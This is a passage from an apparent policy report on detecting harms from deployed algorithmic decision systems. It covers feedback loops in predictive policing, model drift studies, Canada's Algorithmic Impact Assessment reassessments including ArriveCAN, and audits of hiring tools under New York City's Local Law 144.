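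Dividing by the number of patrols would expose the loop, since 70/700 and 30/300 are both 10%. This works only if a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either district. If officers search more people in A, the rate per patrol is also biased, and the reviewer needs data that don't depend on where the police go, such as a household survey of crime victims or results from a few patrols assigned at random. Crimes that residents report are another possible check, although Ensign and colleagues warn that reporting is noisy and uneven between areas.

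When the true crime rates differ slightly, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that the force in the model eventually sends every patrol to B. This can take a very long time. In the urn's average behaviour, B's record count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. From equal starts, A's records would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold before B received nine patrols in ten. In a real city, so small a difference would therefore matter much less than early luck, and a reviewer comparing one year with the next would see almost no change.

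Larger differences between districts take effect faster, especially if old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use from survey data. In one comparison, assigning patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the district with the most past records. The model moved towards sending all of them there over 1,000 simulated days, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Adding residents' reports with equal weight reduced the error but didn't remove it.

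Their remedy is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the force drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, patrols then matched the estimated crime rates. This evidence does not come from observing a police force, and the simulations assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. But the same problem can occur wherever a system learns from cases it selected. An employer, for example, learns how well people perform only if it hires them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a medical example. If doctors withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, nobody will notice when better machines could have saved some of them.

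### How long a harm lasts before somebody notices

If a check can detect the harm, the delay depends on the interval T between checks, the chance p that a given check detects it, and the lag L between that detection and a usable finding. L includes the time spent waiting for outcomes and analysing them.

If the harm begins at a random moment, the next check is T/2 away on average. The mean number of checks needed to notice it is 1/p, so there are 1/p − 1 further intervals after the first check. Adding these up gives

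mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + L = T(1/p − 1/2) + L

If checks are yearly, each has a 50% chance of noticing the harm, and the lag is three months, the mean delay is 12 × 1.5 + 3 = 21 months. With monthly checks that each have only a 20% chance, it is 1 × 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 months. Monthly checks would match the yearly ones even with a 5.4% chance. If the yearly check always noticed the harm, its mean delay would fall from 21 months to 9.

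Both assumptions behind the formula favor scheduled reviews. Harms may not begin at random moments. If a vendor tends to update its software just after the yearly audit, the wait for the first check is a full twelve months, and the mean delay rises from 21 months to 27. Checks also aren't independent when assessors repeat the same questions each year. For harms that their measures can never register, such as those of the urn and the echo chamber, changing how often they check makes no difference.

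The time it takes to learn an outcome varies. Kopanitsa's hospital usually learned within one to three days whether a patient had deteriorated, but a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. An employer may need a year to learn whether a recruit is good at the job, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

### How many people a check needs

Even a well-designed yearly comparison can miss a serious change in a small group. Suppose an employer's screening tool selected 45% of one group's 500 applicants last year and 39% of its 500 applicants this year, while the other group's rate stayed at 50%. The impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and the four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

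The standard error of the change in the selection rate is

√(0.45 × 0.55/500 + 0.39 × 0.61/500) ≈ 0.031

The fall of 0.06 is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the tool's true selection rate had dropped from 45% to 39%, an auditor using that threshold would detect the drop slightly less than half the time, which is close to the 50% chance on which the 21-month delay is based. The auditor would need about 1,060 applicants a year from the group to detect it four times out of five.

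An auditor who checks only whether the ratio is below 0.8 does somewhat better, but if the true value were 0.78, would still see a ratio above 0.8 in about a third of years. These figures assume a clean comparison of two years for a single job. Pooling old data with new would shrink the measured change, and averaging over different jobs could hide it altogether.

Checking more often runs into the same limit. About 42 people from the group apply each month, and if one month is compared with the whole of last year, the fall is less than 0.8 standard errors. With the same threshold, p is about 0.12 and the mean delay, including a three-month lag, is about 11 months. That is shorter than the 21 months for yearly checks, but false alarms are more frequent. When nothing has changed, the yearly test falsely signals a fall about once in 40 years, and the monthly test about once in 40 months. Officials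 who have investigated several false alarms may pay less attention to the next alarm.

Large organisations can also have too few cases to compare groups reliably. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When they first tested a model that predicts death after surgery, its sensitivity, the share of deaths it correctly flagged, was 8.6 percentage points higher for women than for men. The 95% confidence interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. Their test set held roughly 2,600 operations on women, and very few of those patients died. The researchers left out most racial groups because the samples were too small.

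### How often models degrade

The most quoted figure, 91%, comes from work by Vela and colleagues. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that it refers to 128 combinations of a model and a dataset from several fields, and does not estimate what share of deployed tools will degrade. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share, because nobody has measured a random sample of deployed systems. The recent studies show that degradation is common, that it varies enormously in size, and that whether anyone sees it often depends on which measure is used.

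All four of Kopanitsa's systems declined, usually first in calibration. In a system that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 afterwards. The AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then to 0.78. A hospital watching only the AUROC would have had little cause for concern in the first six months, although the risk figures staff use to decide which patients to escalate were already miscalibrated. The imaging system was an exception because its AUROC fell early, from 0.86 to 0.83.

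*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on data from emergency patients in 2016 and 2017, then run on data from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital manager would be about seven beds out on a typical day, although some of the increase was expected because a model fits its own training data unusually well.

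*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of a deployed system. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the algorithm to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million patients. The researchers recalculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. Among patients in the top tenth of risk, the share who were then hospitalised or died did not change significantly up to the 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores it had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the decline since 2016 corresponded to 18,288 extra false positives.

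Most of that fall probably occurred because hospitalisations and deaths dropped from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, mainly around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the algorithm kept flagging a tenth of all patients. In both 2016 and 2020, it flagged about 48% of the patients who were hospitalised or died. Its ranking of patients had hardly worsened, but a flagged patient was now less likely to be hospitalised or die. A yearly review would have passed the system for the first three sets of scores and then found the change. Because it had to wait for outcomes, it would have found the change at least three months after the December scores. It could not have detected a problem that began and ended between two Decembers.

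*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of computer load on 16 data series and found no gradual decline common to all of them. On some machines, though, the errors jumped for a few weeks and then returned to normal. A yearly check would probably miss such a jump, which might still do considerable harm if the system were deciding benefit claims.

Some models stay accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 still scored an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for the best model trained on later years. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary clinical models eight years old lost more than 17% of their AUROC compared with fresh ones, while models built with methods designed for durability lost only 5% to 8%.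 Fraud seems to change faster, perhaps because fraudsters adapt. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud detectors lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, over four successive periods. Retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it.

There is also a case for measuring often and intervening rarely, provided that the drift measure responds to the harm. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared maintenance policies over nine yearly periods. A policy that acted only when a drift measure crossed a threshold retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It cost about 73% less than continuous retraining and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule made performance less steady than leaving the model alone. In the hospital-bed simulation,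 quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly retraining.

Updating a model to correct its overall performance can leave gaps between groups. Davis and colleagues trained models of readmission, death and pneumonia on operations from 2013, tested them every quarter for ten years, and updated one version of each when its overall calibration slipped. Without updates, the accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three models. Updating brought the gap almost back to its starting size in the readmission model and slowed its growth in the death model, but made no difference in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating didn't close that gap. Yet its calibration gap between the sexes narrowed over the same years, because calibration got worse for men. An auditor could truthfully report that fairness had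 improved or worsened, depending on the measure. The researchers built these models for the study, so the results show what can happen in use but not how often.

Public records of failures don't supply the missing rate. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 AI devices on the US market (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after approval. A recall happens only after somebody finds a fault, so this is closer to a count of discovered faults than of all faults. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about incident databases, where a raw count combines people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use. If reports double while use triples and reporting habits stay the same, harm per use has fallen.

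### Which reviews can see which harms

The table assumes that each review is competent and on time. "Monitoring" means continuously tracking the usual quantities, such as inputs, error rates and selection rates.

| How the harm arises | Yearly scheduled review | Change-triggered review | Monitoring | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people apply, or input data deteriorate | Can see it, but up to a year late | Usually silent, because the software is the same | Strong; no need to wait for outcomes | Counts of applicants by type; missing and late fields |
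| The same facts come to mean something else | Can see it once outcomes arrive | Works only if somebody notices the outside change | As fast as outcomes arrive; input monitors miss it | Recent outcomes set against predictions |
| Staff or users put the system to a new use | Can see it if the reviewer asks how people use the system | Strong for a formal decision, weak for gradual change | Weak unless logs record the use | Usage logs; interviews with staff and users |
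| The system's decisions determine which facts anyone records | Passes against the system's own records | Silent | Passes for the same reason | Independent surveys; randomly assigned decisions; records divided by patrols |
| A prediction helps to bring about its own outcome | Accuracy may hold or rise | Silent after launch | Accuracy may hold or rise | A trial or comparison group |
| The gap between groups widens | Misses moderate changes in small groups | Silent | Faster, with more false alarms | Results by group, from more applicants |
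| People ignore alerts, or work moves elsewhere | Misses it if the review covers only accuracy | Silent | Can see it if logs record responses | Override rates; staff workload; reports from staff |

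## Are reassessments carried out? Canada's record

Canada should be one of the easier places to check whether reassessments are carried out, because federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments and, since 2023, must revisit them on a schedule. The published records contain some signs of revision but don't show why departments made the changes. In the case of the ArriveCAN border app, an assessment did not prevent a serious failure.

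### How the score leads to safeguards

According to the Government of Canada, 55 of the questionnaire's 169 risk points concern data and 52 concern the system's impact on people. The other 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

Suppose a benefits model that has run for two years starts refusing eligible people in one region. Nobody has altered the software, so a department that repeated the assessment would give the same answers about the algorithm and the type of decision, and mostly the same answers about the data. Its answers on impact could change only if the officials completing the form already knew about the refusals. One topic in the impact section, how well the system performs for clients with different personal characteristics, might prompt the department to run a test. Otherwise, the form only records what officials already know about the system.

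The score places the system at one of four levels. The table lists the main safeguards for each level in the Treasury Board of Canada's directive, as amended in April 2023.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Reversible and brief | Reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
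| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
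| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A department can lower a system's level by planning safeguards that earn at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, which takes 15% off the risk score. For a system with 95 risk points, the score then falls from 56% to 48%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III. Carrying out the required safeguards afterwards doesn't change the level unless the department does a new assessment.

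Officials have a reason to put off reassessments. Any risk question they couldn't answer at launch got the lowest score, so what they learn later can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. If the total reaches Level III, the department has to find staff to make the final decisions, and the deputy head, who is its most senior civil servant, has to approve the system.

Peer reviewers and the officials who approve the system both do their work before launch. Staff training at Level IV is the only safeguard in the table that the directive makes recurring.

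### A scheduled duty since 2023

The 2021 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's directive required a department to update its assessment only when the system's functionality or scope changed. The third review of the directive added the duty to review assessments on a schedule, so that duty is less than four years old.

That review found problems with the first assessments as well as later ones. Bitar and colleagues reported that departments had published only five assessments since the directive took effect in April 2019, and some of these had appeared after the system was already in use. The directive didn't say when departments had to publish or when peer review should take place, and it didn't require anyone to publish the result of the peer review.

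Bitar and colleagues thought there were innocent reasons for the low number. The directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken up many departments' staff, and some institutions may not have known about the rules. Still, five is very few compared with the more than 300 AI projects that Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, counted in 2019–20. Many of those projects were probably experiments or did not involve decisions about individuals, so it is unclear how many assessments were missing.

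The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) took effect on 25 April 2023 and closed several of these gaps. Departments must now publish the assessment and the peer review, or a summary of the review, before launch. The directive also now covers decisions about government employees, such as hiring and security screening, and has stricter rules on testing for bias.

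For future reviews, people whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted asked for a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, better assessments that are easier to find, and a study of whether the existing requirements work. In the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials replied that they would check compliance with the directive's transparency rules through the government's general framework for judging how departments are managed. That check can establish that a department has published its assessment, but not that the assessment is right.

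The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains the draft amendments, which added a requirement that a senior official approve each update of an assessment. That requirement seems to have been adopted, because in its May 2026 guidance the government tells departments to "review, approve and update" their published assessments on a schedule, including after changes to functionality or scope. Requiring an official to approve each update should at least make it easier to find out who is responsible for a missing one.

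Section 6.3 of the directive separately requires processes for monitoring a system's outcomes on a schedule. The 2024 draft would have departments look for unfair outcomes as well as unintended ones, and check compliance with human rights obligations. It would also have them record clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, then use these records to find and correct faults. This is probably the fourth review's most valuable proposal for catching emergent harms, because an official who repeats the questionnaire from memory may have very little evidence, while a year of recorded complaints and overrides would provide evidence that was unavailable at launch.

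The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that a senior official confirm each system's compliance in a report to the Secretariat, which would publish a yearly summary. But the report would be due before launch, so it could confirm only that a department planned to reassess its system, not that it had done so.

Departments have also lacked a clear idea of how good an assessment must be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people putting it into practice had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Without a standard, a department can report that it has updated its assessment whether it spent a month examining refusals or only changed the date on last year's form.

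Departments may also have had less help than they needed, because the six-monthly reviews of the directive itself overlapped. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to complete. Bitar and colleagues wrote that one or even two reviews were likely to be under way at any time of year, which left the team less time to help departments apply the rules.

### Changes that count, and systems left out

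The Government of Canada calls for a new assessment when a change to a system could affect the decision. Giving the system to another department to use for that department's own service counts as a significant change, but moving it unchanged from a department's computers to a cloud provider does not. When a department retrains a system, it has to judge whether the effect on how the system works is significant.

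This allows a large change to build up in small steps. Suppose a department retrains its model every month, and each version refuses half a percentage point more applicants than the last. After a year the refusal rate has risen from 30% to 36%. Because no single month's change looks significant, a department that compares each version only with the previous one may never have seen a reason to reopen the assessment. A scheduled review would help if the reviewer compared the current system with the one the department originally assessed.

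Some systems are exempt from the directive. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems. Systems that departments built before April 2020 are also exempt until someone modifies them significantly. A model built in 2018 and left unchanged therefore needs no assessment, even though conditions have had more time to change since it was built than they have for newer models.

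### What the portal's dates show

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put the number of published assessments at 22 in August 2024. No published study seems to have counted how many have a second version.

The portal gives each record's release date and the date it was last modified. In a partial sample of fourteen assessment records, as they stood in March 2026, these dates give a rough indication of how often departments return to their assessments. Eleven of the fourteen were already public when the World Privacy Forum made its count.

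Twelve of the fourteen assessments (86%) have a modification date more than a week after release, but eight of those dates probably reflect a bulk edit of the records rather than reassessments. All eight fall between 20 and 22 November 2024, and the Open Government Portal gives 21 November 2024 as the modification date for the blank questionnaire too. The eight records belong to five organisations, including Veterans Affairs, the immigration department and the federal police. These organisations are unlikely to have finished eight reassessments in the same three days.

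That leaves four records, two of them from the immigration department. The Open Government Portal lists the visitor records project, the border agency's remote reporting app, the visa triage system and the pay assistant.

| System | Released | Last modified | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of overseas applications for temporary resident visas | 21 January 2022 | 27 January 2025 | 36 |
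| Analytics for visitor records | 7 October 2022 | 21 February 2025 | 28 |
| AI assistant for a backlog of federal pay cases | 18 April 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 11 |
| Remote reporting to the border agency by smartphone | 13 November 2024 | 2 February 2026 | 15 |

These dates are compatible with reassessment, but the listings do not include reasons for the changes. The immigration department may have rescored its visa triage after three years of use, or it may have added a peer review or replaced a faulty file. The listings also do not show whether officials at any of the three organisations recorded a harm they had seen while a system was in use.

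The true rate of reassessment could be lower or higher than four in fourteen. Some of the four changes may have been clerical. But the portal displays only the latest date, so if a department carefully reassessed its system in June 2024, the November edit would have hidden that reassessment.

Comparing scores between versions is also difficult because the form has grown. An earlier edition had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Government of Canada, while the current one has 65 and 41. A system's score could therefore change considerably between two assessments even if neither the system nor its effects had changed. The form records whether a project is at the design or implementation stage, and neither term describes a system in its third year of use very well.

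### ArriveCAN

From February 2020 to September 2022, a series of emergency orders set conditions for entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Canada Border Services Agency and the Public Health Agency of Canada collected information mainly through ArriveCAN, a mobile and web application, to determine which conditions applied to each traveller and whether travellers were meeting them.

An error in version 3.0 of ArriveCAN, released on 28 June 2022, led to mistaken quarantine notifications for about 10,000 fully vaccinated travellers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). The Commissioner, an officer of Parliament independent of the two agencies, published these findings eleven months after the release.

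An impact assessment already existed. The Open Government Portal gives its release date as 27 October 2021, eight months before version 3.0. But the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* covered only one component of ArriveCAN, the automated scanning of travellers' proof of vaccination with software that reads text from images. Officials could have described the scanner's risks fully without considering what would happen if the application sent the wrong instructions to someone whose documents were in order.

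Version 3.0 might have prompted a reassessment. The rule then in force required an update only if functionality or scope had changed, and a new version can be a substantial upgrade or mostly maintenance. If the agencies had treated it as an upgrade and completed the whole form before release, they would have answered questions about personal information, how long the effects last and whether clients could challenge a decision. Those answers would not have exposed the error unless somebody already knew about it. In terms of the four-step test, the agencies would have carried out the reassessment without measuring anything that the harm changed.

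An ordinary software test had a better chance of catching the error. A tester could have entered a fully vaccinated traveller's details into the new version and checked the instructions it gave. After release, the agencies could have counted how many travellers with accepted proof of vaccination received quarantine notifications each day. Few if any should have, so a jump would have been obvious immediately.

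The current requirement for scheduled reviews would probably not have helped either. A yearly review, counted from the release of the assessment, would have been due on 27 October 2022, after the emergency orders had ended on 30 September.

ArriveCAN is better evidence about reviews triggered by change than about drift or feedback loops. The software changed on a known date, and an assessment of part of the system was available to reopen. The evidence about drift and feedback loops is weak because the harm came from a programming error and arrived all at once. No published account credits the assessment with finding the error, and its focus on document scanning made it poorly suited to detecting the wrong notifications.

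The portal's modification dates can also be mistaken for reassessment dates. The ArriveCAN record is one of the eight modified in November 2024, and a researcher who made that mistake would conclude that the Public Health Agency had re-examined its vaccination scanner more than two years after the border orders lapsed.

### Repairs that nobody sees

A defender of the Canadian system could object that this evidence comes from published records, while the benefit of reassessment lies inside the department. The government advises departments to complete the form with a team from several disciplines, and to consult lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. When such a group meets again after a year, someone may mention that staff keep overriding the system for one type of applicant, and a programmer could then fix the fault. The published answers might not change, because the form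 has questions about matters such as whether clients can appeal, not about specific faults.

This is plausible, and it would be unfair to treat a lack of reported faults on the portal as proof of neglect. But departments already have to publish their updated assessments, so adding a sentence about a fault and its repair would take little effort. Currently, a department that found and fixed three faults may look the same on the portal as one that didn't check for any.

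The defender can also point to peer review, which is more thorough than the questionnaire. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers check a department's answers against its documents. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They also examine evidence of bias testing and should have access to the model where possible. Two competent outside reviewers would be more likely to notice if a department had understated its risks, whether from ignorance or optimism.

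Those outsiders review the system before launch, however. The guide acknowledges that models can perform differently over time, but at that stage a reviewer can only confirm that the department has a process for managing later risks. A significant modification should lead to another peer review, since the modified system has to comply with the directive. A scheduled update to the assessment does not require one if the system is unmodified, so the department is again assessing itself in the case where drift is most likely to go unnoticed.

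Peer review is also less independent than the term may suggest. The department selects the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists among possible conflicts of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but the department itself decides whether a conflict is serious enough to end the agreement.

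### What would settle the question

The public evidence can't establish whether Canadian departments reassess their systems on time, let alone whether those reassessments find harm. Better records would help a lot, and most would take little effort to keep.

The portal could keep every version of an assessment. Departments already publish most of their answers as data files as well as documents, so anyone could compare two versions question by question. Each changed answer would need a short reason, such as new software, a change in who applies, or a problem staff had noticed while using the system. Departments would also have to publish their review interval. The directive lets them choose it, so unless they publish it, an outsider can't tell whether a three-year gap breaks the rules or follows the department's plan.

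Finding repairs that don't appear in the public record would require inspecting departments' own files. So few assessments have been published that the Treasury Board Secretariat or the Auditor General could examine all of them. For each system, inspectors would look for dated reviews, the complaints and overrides available to the reviewers, and any changes to the system that followed. They would also need to search for systems that should have an assessment but don't, because a department that neglects the first assessment is unlikely to do later ones carefully.

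If the files showed that departments reviewed their systems on time and found several faults before anyone complained, the defenders would be right, and Canada would mainly need to publish more. Missing or copied reviews would support those who put enforcement first. If departments reviewed their systems on time and reported nothing, while their complaint files held clear patterns of harm, stricter deadlines would achieve little, and the Treasury Board would do better to change what reviewers have to examine.

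## Do yearly audits show change? New York City's hiring law

Canada's published assessments contain few figures that an outsider could compare from one year to the next. New York City's Local Law 144 should produce such figures, because it requires an independent auditor to calculate the same ratios every year and the employer to publish the results. So far the law has produced very few usable comparisons. Researchers could find a second-year report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and those pairs omit much of the information needed to interpret the differences.

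### Which tools the law covers

The city council passed the law in 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) published draft rules in September 2022, replaced them that December and adopted a final version in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score or classify candidates, if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment. DLA Piper explains that, under the city's rules, software meets this test when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by other factors. The law therefore applies to a résumé score that makes up 40% of a decision if no other factor counts for more than 30%, but not if an interview makes up the other 60%.

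Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law applies well before a job offer. According to the DCWP, it does not apply when an employer uses software to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates for a specific position. For the law to apply, the job must also have a link to an office in the city. Candidates who live in the city must get ten business days' notice that the employer will use such a tool.

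The one-year limit on an audit runs from the date the auditor carried it out. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must publish a summary that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection or scoring rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

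Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes that figure every year.

### The ratio and the cut-off

If a tool that selects people advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If the tool advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78.

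Many tools only give each candidate a score. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this cutoff unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds and few would interview the top half of applicants.

The choice of cut-off can greatly change the ratio. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores with the same bell-shaped spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it selects 7.8% of the lower-scoring group and 12.2% of the other, a ratio of 0.64. An employer that tightened its cut-off from the top half to the top tenth would make its hiring far more unequal,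 but the next audit would still show 0.82.

### The first 116 audits

The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues began searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors when enforcement started, and spent hundreds of hours searching. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

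At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women as a whole. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% figure is compatible with an earlier finding, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. One audit can contain as many as 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 18 of them would have a 52% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Ratios within an audit are not independent, but the calculation shows that a reader can conclude little from a single low ratio,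 especially one that appears in one year's audit but not the next.

Auditors also differed on which groups could serve as the comparator, the group whose selection rate is the denominator. Under the city's definition it is the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Even if all auditors followed the definition, the comparator could change between audits. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black applicants in both years. In the first year, White applicants have the highest rate, 50%, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.80. In the second, a small group of applicants of two or more races reaches 55%, and the ratio drops to 0.73 although the tool still selects 40% of Black applicants. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that older methods of testing for disparate impact choose the protected group before anyone looks at the data, and that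 the city's approach loses statistical validity by departing from them.

Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind of data the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had no apparent connection with the tool. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another every group had the same selection rate. A tool could become severely biased between two audits that used such data without any effect on the published ratios.

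### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, people with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The rules forbid auditors from inferring someone's race or sex, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that the practice continues. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female.

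Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. For a group *a*, let a_app be the number of known applicants, a_sel the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to *a*, its selection rate SR_a would lie within these bounds:

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR_a ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

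The lower bound treats every unknown applicant as rejected, and the upper bound treats them all as selected. Dividing both by the rate of the most selected group gives bounds for the impact ratio. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be from 40/120 (33%) to 60/120 (50%). Dividing by the men's rate of 50% turns the reported ratio of 0.8 into a range from 0.67 to 1.

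For 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check in this way, the lower bound was below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided those applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%. The true share is probably closer to 28% than to 70%, although people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race, in which case the proportions would differ between missing and known applicants.

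Auditors could easily narrow the range, because an employer knows whether it selected an applicant even when it doesn't know that person's sex. If the tool selected 9 of the 20 unknown applicants, the worst case for women is that all 11 rejected applicants were women and none of the 9 selected ones were. Women's selection rate would then be 40/111, or 36%. In the best case it would be 49/109, or 45%. The ratio would therefore lie between 0.72 and 0.90. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex. Local Law 144 does not require them to do so.

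Comparisons over time are affected most, because each year has its own range of possible ratios. If the selection rate for a group of 500 applicants of known race falls from 45% to 39% while the most selected group stays at 50%, the ratio seems to fall from 0.90 to 0.78. But with 50 more applicants of unknown race each year, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.00 in the first year and from 0.71 to 0.89 in the second, so it could have been 0.85 in both.

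### From 2023 to 2024

Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, of which 13 were followed by another in 2024. The other twelve employers did not necessarily break the law. An audit carried out in December 2023 was valid until December 2024, a month after the last audits in the sample, and some employers may have stopped using the tool or moved the report to another page. Still, a yearly audit requirement should have produced more than 13 pairs.

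Nearly all the 2024 reports had the same auditor and the same kind of data as the year before, but the period the data covered varied much more. Some seem to have used data from the same period as the earlier audit, some used newer data, and some mixed the two. An auditor who analyses the same records again should get the same ratios, even if the tool has changed since the first audit. The DCWP permits auditors to reuse old data because the law does not specify which period the data must come from. If an auditor limits the data to a particular period, the summary should explain why.

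Even finding both reports is hard, because employers and auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues saved and published permanent copies, but they lost one report that disappeared from its website before they had checked their figures.

Even when both reports are still available, readers often can't tell whether the vendor substantially changed the tool between them, because the reports lack a version number or any other indication. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job the tool was used for.

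Suppose a ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.88. The vendor may have removed a biased variable, the employer may have started using the tool for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs, or more Black applicants with strong qualifications may have applied. Only the first fixes the tool, and readers usually can't tell from a published summary which of these happened.

Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results in seemingly separate reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same analyses. This may be legal, because employers can share data, but a reader who saw the same ratio at four companies might mistake it for four independent measurements.

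### Pooling old data with new

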